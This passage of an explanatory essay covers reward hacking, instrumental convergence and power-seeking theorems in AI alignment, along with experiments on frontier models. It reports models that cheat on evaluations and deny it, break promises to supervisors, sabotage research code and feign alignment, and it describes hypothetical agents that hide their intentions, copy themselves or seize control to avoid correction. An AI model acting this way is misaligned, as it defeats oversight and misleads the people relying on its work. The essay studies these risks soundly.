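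These analyses describe what reward favours, which a system won't necessarily learn. A model can't be rewarded for a violation it never tries, and one with a strong aversion to breaking rules may rarely try. The results also don't depend on the system wanting reward. Training would strengthen a habit, a desire to finish the task or a desire for reward if any of them led to violations that the monitor missed.

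### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future agents would become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human writing. The agents' rewards would come from measurable facts about the world, such as profit, exam results or energy consumption.

Silver and Sutton proposed to let users steer such an agent. A neural network could build a reward from heart rate, sleep and daily steps for a user who asked to get fitter, or from exam results for one learning Spanish. Users would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. The agent would thus optimise the measurements, while the network that chooses them would optimise the user's approval. Silver said in a podcast that an agent that began to cover the world in paperclips would register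 people's distress and change course, although he didn't claim to have all the answers.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way, but thinks the plan for steering it would fail. He compares the possible rewards to a 100-dimensional snake pit, where a clever way of choosing between the snakes doesn't help. An agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise forever. An agent given five years to teach someone Spanish might copy itself, amass money and bribe the examiner. Adding the user's approval to the reward would give the agent a reason to extract that approval by force.

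Developers normally switch off a misbehaving agent, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time, and to make a lot of money, until an agent is good enough at planning to prepare for this correction by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. So Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme might work for years and still fail when it mattered most. For it to fail this way, the agent would have to acquire a goal that conflicts with people's interests and become able to resist correction before anyone notices.

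Byrnes allows that the agent might not pursue its reward, since its learned values might differ from the reward function, as they do in a person who declines a drug. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if that difference cancelled out the flaws in the reward function and left the agent kind. Most people are kind partly because their brains find kindness and fitting in rewarding in themselves, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for a machine. Without such a reward function, an agent could learn everything about what people feel and use it as a hunter uses knowledge of his prey.

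He makes an exception for current language models. They have learned by imitating people, so he takes their apparent niceness as some evidence that they really are nice, though he sees signs that reinforcement learning is eroding it. In a 2025 reply to a comment, he expected the dishonesty of models like o3 to be a minor problem that companies would soon correct. That was too optimistic, since Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that recent leading models still hack their rewards, and in more sophisticated ways.

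Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists and has worked on finding one. His examples show convincingly that heart rates and satisfaction scores are inadequate rewards for an agent with unlimited power. They don't rule out combining learning from experience with imitation, as language model developers already do, but nobody knows how much reinforcement learning this approach can include before it fails.

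### A harmless motive

If developers can't prevent training from rewarding some cheating, they might still influence which motive those rewards strengthen. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes giving a model a relatively harmless desire to score well on its current task. This desire would absorb the effects of faulty rewards, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam. Those rewards might otherwise strengthen a wish for power or a general willingness to deceive.

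Developers would teach the model about this desire before reinforcement learning, for instance by training it on documents that describe the desire. One suggested comparison is a pupil who wants good grades. She cares whether her work meets the teacher's standards, and would still be proud of it if the teacher wrote down the wrong mark. Likewise, changing a number stored in a computer wouldn't satisfy the model's desire, because the score it wants would not be that number.

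People using the model would promise it the maximum score whatever it does, as long as it does nothing dangerous. During training, a model that struggled with a program might have made it exit early to fake a pass on the tests. If the model believed the promise, it would have no reason to cheat and could follow its other motives, which its developers hope are good. Cohen's agent would still keep trying to make its reward more certain.

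The promise would also not satisfy an instrumental reward-seeker, which wants a high score as a means to something else. It would not stop a model that cheats out of habit either, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The desire could also make cheating more common during training, or crowd out the good motives that are supposed to take over once it is satisfied. A model that has learned to work hard only for a score might stop trying when the score is guaranteed.

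In a related method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't come to associate cheating with disobedience. Redwood Research thinks the two methods could work together, and notes that models trained with inoculation prompting still cheat somewhat. When it published the spillway proposal, it was running experiments on the idea but had no results to report.

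Hu and colleagues, including Turner, tested a different way to contain the effects of cheating. When a monitor detects a cheat, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, the method prevented even cheats the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

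## Whether the pursuit of reward leads to the pursuit of power

A coding model can fake a pass on its tests without trying to take control of anything. To argue that pursuing reward leads to catastrophe, one must also show that a system that wants reward (or whatever else training has taught it to want) would seek power over people. Writers who argue this mostly rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means.

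### The same means for different ends

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a highly intelligent system will try to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal is. Bostrom's list is nearly the same but adds better technology. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A dead machine can't make paperclips or collect reward either. A machine also has a reason to keep its present goal, as Dung argued about the paperclip machine. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that many of these means to a final goal are forms of power.

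Bostrom calls a means convergent if having it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such a means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to this inference. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail.

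Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also separates usefulness from pursuit, and adds that agents may pursue power without pursuing very much of it:

| Claim about power | The same claim about money |
|---|---|
| It would be useful to agents with many different goals | Nearly everyone could use more money |
| Such agents are likely to pursue it | Most people work for pay |
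| They are likely to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity | Hardly anyone tries to take over the world |

Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such scruples, or that their scruples would be too weak to stop them.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

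Alex Turner worked on a mathematical version of instrumental convergence before he argued that reward is not the goal of trained systems. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that moves between a finite number of situations, or states, each of which gives some reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that earns the highest possible return.

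They define the power of a state as the reward that an optimal agent could get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the highest return the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

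Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has only one state available, with an average reward of 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two rooms will choose the better one. The better of two random numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With nine rooms, its power would be 9/10. Power in this sense measures how many good options an agent has, and does not depend on whether others lose their options.

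The word "most" in these theorems also has a special meaning. Suppose the cleaning robot must end up permanently in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the bedroom. If the rewards are 5 for off, 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the bedroom, the robot does best to let someone turn it off. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the three states, and "off" gets the 5 in two of them. In the other four, the robot does best to stay on. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour an action if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

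"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain conditions, most reward functions favour one action over another if the options it leaves the agent include all those the other would leave, after some relabelling of states. The paper also proves that if an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions favour avoiding any particular state that it could never leave. Models of an agent's environment often represent shutdown as such a state, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

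In Pac-Man, for instance, a player that runs into a ghost reaches a "game over" state and stays there, while a player that survives can reach thousands of other states. Most ways of assigning rewards to these states make it best to avoid the ghost, although few of those ways resemble the game's actual scoring.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the result for a small example in which the agent could stay in any of four states, one of them shutdown. At least three-quarters of the reshufflings in this example favour avoiding shutdown, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. They also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

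Real systems rarely find optimal policies, and Turner has since called the focus on them misleading. Turner and Tadepalli showed that these tendencies appear even without an optimal policy, as long as the system's decision-making is retargetable. Roughly, this means that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the system to different outcomes. This makes the mathematics more relevant to trained networks, though it still describes what happens across many possible targets, not what one particular network will do.

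Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. They conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems do not cover this. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is usually not the best strategy. One route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of reward functions.

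### What the theorems leave unshown

Thorstad objects mainly to the inference that an agent that keeps its options open would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve goals. An agent that wants to save the whales or help humanity will seek power in this sense too. Resistance to shutdown would make a hostile agent harder to stop, but it doesn't show that an agent is hostile.

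He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could avoid the danger simply by telling their agents about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd, it is presumably because an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. But then we can infer little from the number of states about whether an agent would avoid shutdown either.

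This is a good objection, since the number of states depends partly on how someone describes the situation. It has less force against the informal argument about fetching coffee. A robot that wants clean rooms has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, because either would stop it from cleaning.

Thorstad objects that reshuffling is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, far more reshufflings favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. Designers also don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

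In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad examines an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. They divide the universe into regions, one of which contains humanity, and give an agent preferences about the state of each. An agent that doesn't care about the human region will take its resources whenever it gains by using them elsewhere. Even an agent that cares will do so if it gains enough. For example, an agent that would lose at most 100 units of value by ruining the human region will take the resources if it can gain 120 by using them elsewhere.

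Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans, whose welfare he cares little about. He says the designers could simply give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. That works in the model, where designers choose the weights directly. It is less reassuring about systems trained by reward, because their designers choose a grader and can't be sure which values training will produce.

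He also thinks such models describe a wise fool, an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but with the simple motives of a basic reinforcement learner. This resembles Müller and Cannon's objection to the orthogonality thesis and has the same weakness, since skill at gaining power may not require good judgement about what to use it for.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligent agent, Sia, are randomly sampled from all possible desires. In his model, Sia assigns a value to every fully detailed way the world could go, and we can't infer the value she assigns to one from the values she assigns to others. If two options have different expected results, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, so she is no more likely to prefer seizing the world's energy than leaving it alone.

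When Gallow's hypothetical AI, Sia, has three or more options, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. If an option has only one possible result, its value to her is the value of that result, which may be very high or very low. If it has many, its value is their average, which is less likely to be extreme and therefore less likely to be the highest. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances that she chooses each of three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

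Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards options that leave her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. If Sia is a new and disruptive presence, ending her own life might even leave less to chance than continuing it.

Gallow's results differ from those of Turner and colleagues partly because Turner and colleagues attach reward to states, however the agent reaches them, while Gallow lets his hypothetical agent, Sia, care about how things happen. If Sia wants to calculate digits of pi without interruption, she may not want to stop to conquer the world, even if she could calculate more digits afterwards.

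But the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent makes her very unlike a system that anyone would build. An agent that wants paperclips prefers most worlds with many paperclips to most worlds with few, and controlling factories and metal helps bring about many of the worlds it prefers. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about safe proxies had a similar weakness. Gallow's results show that ignorance about an agent's desires is not enough to predict a takeover, but they are much less informative about agents with ordinary goals. He concludes that understanding the danger requires less speculation and more empirical work.

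Other philosophers question different parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, although even Gallow thinks it favours doing so. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support that reasoning.

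Tarsney tries to repair the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful. His agents also have random goals, but he doesn't assume that their preferences for different outcomes are independent. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of preferences is ruled out, and that an agent isn't indifferent to everything. He defines one position as giving an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If a position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If it widens the agent's choices in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

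Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The better position depends on the agent:

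| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This difficulty does not arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position better serves an agent's preferences over outcomes. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about an agent with a good chance of taking over the world, and not very informative about one surrounded by powerful rivals.

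Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He also allows that an agent might dislike the act of seizing power, whatever it could then do with that power. But he observes that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent tending to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Whether seizing power is worthwhile also depends on how long the agent has to enjoy the results. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.9 a step by doing its job. It could instead spend 50 steps trying to seize control of its reward, earning nothing in the meantime. With probability p it succeeds and earns 1 on every later step. Otherwise it earns nothing more. If it has N steps left, its expected rewards are

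working: 0.9N

seizing control: p(N − 50)

If p is 0.95, seizing control is worthwhile only when 0.95N − 47.5 is greater than 0.9N, which means N must be above 950. If p is 0.9, it is never worthwhile, because the agent can't make up for the 50 lost steps however long the future is.

| Chance of success | When seizing control pays |
|---|---|
| 99% | With more than 550 steps left |
| 95% | With more than 950 steps left |
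| 91% | With more than 4,550 steps left |
| 90% or less | Never |

Discounting has a similar effect. If the agent operates indefinitely, a 95 per cent chance of success justifies trying to seize control only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.9989. At γ = 0.99, seizing control is worth only 64 per cent as much as working. At γ = 0, the agent has no reason even to keep options open for later.

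An agent that cares only about reward within an episode of 200 steps would therefore keep working. But a short episode protects people only against slow plans. If an attempt to seize control has a 95 per cent chance of success, it yields more expected reward than working when the agent has more than 19 times as many steps left as the attempt takes. For a five-step plan, that means more than 95 steps. The agent might tape over a camera, but it would have no reason to build Cohen's comet defence, because it wouldn't care what happened to the camera after the episode.

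An agent that cares about reward beyond the episode, or about some lasting result such as paperclips, may have millions of steps ahead of it, so the 50 lost steps hardly matter. It mainly has to compare its chance of success with what it already earns. It can also wait. If its chance is 85 per cent now but will probably reach 95 per cent in a year, it does best to work well for a year and then try. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warns that agents with long-term goals might for this reason behave well long after developers deploy them.

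Training does not reward a system for giving up reward in one episode to gain more in a later one, which is some reason to expect its time horizon to be limited. But an instrumental reward-seeker, which pursues reward as a means to goals beyond the task, may earn exactly the same reward as a model whose goals don't extend beyond the task. Developers can't tell which kind of model they have from the length of their training episodes.

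Developers can try to build agents with short horizons, for instance by using short episodes, heavy discounting or tasks with deadlines. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe an agent that is sealed in a room with its operator and cares only about reward it receives before the door opens. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. This agent might drive dangerously on the way to the shop, but it has no reason to acquire advanced technology, hoard resources or conquer the world, because doing so would only delay the delivery.

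The main drawback of short horizons is that people also want help with long projects. An agent that ignores next year's results would be a poor choice to run a company, so a developer who insisted on short horizons might lose customers to one who didn't. People could divide a long project into short tasks and judge the result of each. But the judge would have to foresee how each result will affect the project later, so an AI judge would need a long horizon itself.

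Developers could also make ordinary work more rewarding. If the agent in the example reliably earned 0.95 a step by working, it would never gain by trying to seize power with a 95 per cent chance of success. Redwood Research's promise of a maximum score is the extreme version of this idea, though an agent that doubted the promise might still have reason to secure its score by force.

### Carlsmith's six premises

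Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the worry about power as an argument and gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

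| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
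| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022, he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Someone who now considers the first two premises settled but keeps his other numbers gets 9.9 per cent.

Instrumental convergence matters most to premises 3 and 4. If a critic such as Thorstad persuades a reader to halve the probability of premise 3, the overall probability halves too. Premise 5 is far from certain even if premise 4 is true. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and Carlsmith expects people to respond to damage on that scale. He notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and says serious AI failures might lead to recalls, new laws or international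 bans. He also worries that the response could come too late if capabilities advanced very quickly, or that competition could keep developers from slowing down.

Carlsmith discusses several reasons why multiplying many probabilities can give misleading results. When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, disempowerment might seem much more likely than it does now. People are also often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent can give the conclusion a probability of at most 53 per cent with six premises, and 28 per cent with twelve.

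The product also leaves out other routes to the same result. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if premise 2 were false. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Cappelen and colleagues' calculation instead gives too high a figure, as Dung pointed out.

As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is also about 5 per cent, but he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. When he tried low and high values for each of the six, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also says that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about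 it too, which may have influenced him in ways that are hard to correct.

### Whether language agents lower the risk

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini offered a reason to doubt premise 3 in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program built around a language model. A person states a goal in ordinary words, the model writes a plan, and the program carries it out and reports the results so the model can adjust it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, because language models understand moral considerations well and are therefore less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

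Thorstad tested this with an example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with this goal, and it suggested a range of sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

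He also argues that well-known examples of systems learning the wrong goal often involve very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to treat keys as a goal. When keys were plentiful, it collected them instead of opening chests, and any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean. It is weaker evidence about what they will do, since GPT-4o only had to answer a question and would have earned no reward by giving everyone tumours. The contrast between language agents and reinforcement learning is also less clear now that developers use reinforcement learning to train the language models themselves. A system might understand a stated goal but have learned, from thousands of rewarded attempts, to do whatever passes the tests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument still gives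 developers a reason to express goals in words where they can, and to limit how far reward training changes the model that interprets those goals.

### Whether disempowerment must be catastrophic

Carlsmith gave a probability of 95 per cent to premise 6, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but wrote that he hadn't thought about it very much. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of control, and people could in principle live well without control. It is an existential catastrophe only if it also destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future.

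One agent can sometimes gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But when agents want different things and won't give way, as with an AI system and the people trying to shut it down, one can usually get what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

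Even then, as Cappelen and colleagues accept, the system may not want enough power to ruin everyone else. Carlsmith also considers arrangements in which people share power with systems they can no longer correct, but doubts that these arrangements would last if the systems had long-term goals and could keep gaining power.

Some people might be optimistic about a future that AI systems controlled completely, because the systems might be conscious and happy, or share some human values. Carlsmith does not expect intelligence alone to make their goals good. He thinks humanity might one day be right to share power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, but he wants people to choose this knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

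Thorstad lists several philosophical views on which a future without humanity would not be a catastrophe. Some philosophers hold that creating happy people does not make the world better, so it would be no loss if future generations never existed. Others fear that our descendants would suffer, or think that wiser and more numerous successors might replace us. These views concern people who do not exist yet, so they don't justify killing or enslaving the people alive during a takeover.

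Thorstad also notes that some recent authors count only bad outcomes as existential catastrophes. On that definition, whether the loss of human control is a catastrophe depends on what the systems would then do with the world. An agent that wanted only reward would give little cause for optimism, since it would use whatever it took from people to protect its reward.

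## What experiments and incidents show

No AI system has taken over anything larger than a computer network to get its reward, so the argument about power remains a prediction. Researchers can already test whether training by reward makes a system act on its beliefs about what earns reward, which is an earlier step in that argument. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a direct test of this on versions of OpenAI's model o3.

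### Whether reward training produces reward-seeking

The researchers first had to make a model believe that its grader would reward something different from what its users or developers wanted. Stating this in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

To give o3 a belief, researchers trained it on thousands of invented news articles, textbooks and company memos describing a world in which the belief was true. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, because the copies might have imitated the description.

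Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to finish its programming task. The researchers repeated this about 300 times for each copy, with versions of o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
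|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. In a second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, beliefs about the grader again affected the late version much more than the early one.

The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but changed little when it learned that the grader rewarded finished work, perhaps because reinforcement learning had already taught it to expect that.

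The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The grader's preference had more influence on the model's style as training went on, whether it conflicted with the preference of the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When those other preferences conflicted with each other, the model's choices changed much less over training. The increase in the grader's influence was clear in two of the four main sets of programming tasks and uncertain in the other two.

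To check the method, they applied it to models with known habits. Redwood Research had trained two open models to cheat on programming tests. Learning to cheat increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 versions in these experiments are unreleased snapshots from a training run aimed purely at capabilities. They lacked the safety training that a company gives a model before release, and the researchers then altered them further with false documents. The 87 per cent figure is therefore not evidence of how often ChatGPT breaks promises to its users. It supports premise 2 of the five-step argument, that a capable system's goal may conflict with what people value, because it shows what reward training can produce before anyone tries to correct it.

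The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and vigji could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3. It also doesn't show whether the models seek reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal. It doesn't meet Turner's test for a reward optimiser either, because the models broke promises in order to finish a task but did not interfere with their reward signal.

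### How often current models cheat

Reward hacking is easier to measure than reward-seeking, because researchers need to know only what a model did, not why. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

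The models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning too, according to passages from the institute's report in *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). As far as the institute knew, it had caught all the cheating in the results it published, though it couldn't count any it had missed.

Models cheat in this way even when they understand the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) found that models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. This is good evidence for premise 3, that greater capability does not correct the goal, because these models cheated despite understanding what people wanted better than the boat-racing agent could have.

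Some models cheat more than others, however. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. A Claude model had the lowest rate of cheating, zero. Of two closely related models, the one with more reinforcement learning cheated more. That fits the findings on o3, though one pair of models can't show how large the effect usually is.

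*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, December 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and details of the method.

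| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The robot that swept dirt under the rugs would also count as cheating.

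Differences between the best models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The 25 scenarios count equally, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 per cent. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers. Still, the gap between 1 and 60 per cent is far too large to be noise, and it suggests that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating that such tests detect.

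### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks can lead a model to much worse behaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training programme. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a programming assistant, it tried to sabotage the study's code.

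Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed.

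With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but showed much less of the other misconduct. The reward was the same and only the description of what earned it had changed, so reward alone did not determine how the model learned to behave in general. This may be similar to poker, where bluffing doesn't make someone more dishonest because it is part of the game. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable behaviour outside training.

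In the 2025 experiment, the researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a later, larger experiment in which Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on many real training tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. Anthropic considers this a plausible picture of what an actual training run would look like if it had not worked hard to prevent and detect cheating. This model also learned to cheat, and what it learned carried over beyond the training tasks. The experiment is more realistic evidence for premise 2, though it describes what Anthropic's precautions are meant to prevent, not the models it sells.

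The same pattern can appear when a model learns from examples instead of reward. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. The model's rate of cheating on unfamiliar tasks where cheating would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. Other models had generated the tasks, so nobody was at risk, and GPT-4.1 may have treated the dangers as fictional. But the result weakens the assumption that a model will cheat only when little is at stake.

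Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' attempts. When Vaid told agents that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

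Detecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents also carried the habit over to new problems. When the record was empty, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of the others. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

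One would expect reward-seekers to be sensitive to the label "accepted", as these agents were. But the agents also readily copied rejected cheats, which is harder to explain by reward-seeking and looks more like imitation. The result means that developers who test a model alone may greatly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If training on bad behaviour makes a model worse in general, training on good behaviour might have the opposite effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. In one type, the model had to admit uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific result. They mixed a small amount of this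 material into otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning.

The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Both models started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power for reinforcement learning. In another version of the experiment, the special training covered only conversations about health, yet the model also cheated and deceived less in other areas. When the researchers left out all health and science conversations, the model's health answers still improved.

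The improvement also persisted under some attempts to undo it. Prompts to adopt a harmful character had less effect on the model with the beneficial training than on the comparison model, while both responded about equally well to prompts asking for more helpful health answers. The researchers then trained two models to give bad medical advice. The bad behavior spread to other kinds of misconduct much less in the model with the beneficial training, but the other model in this comparison had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the difference might come from reinforcement learning in general.

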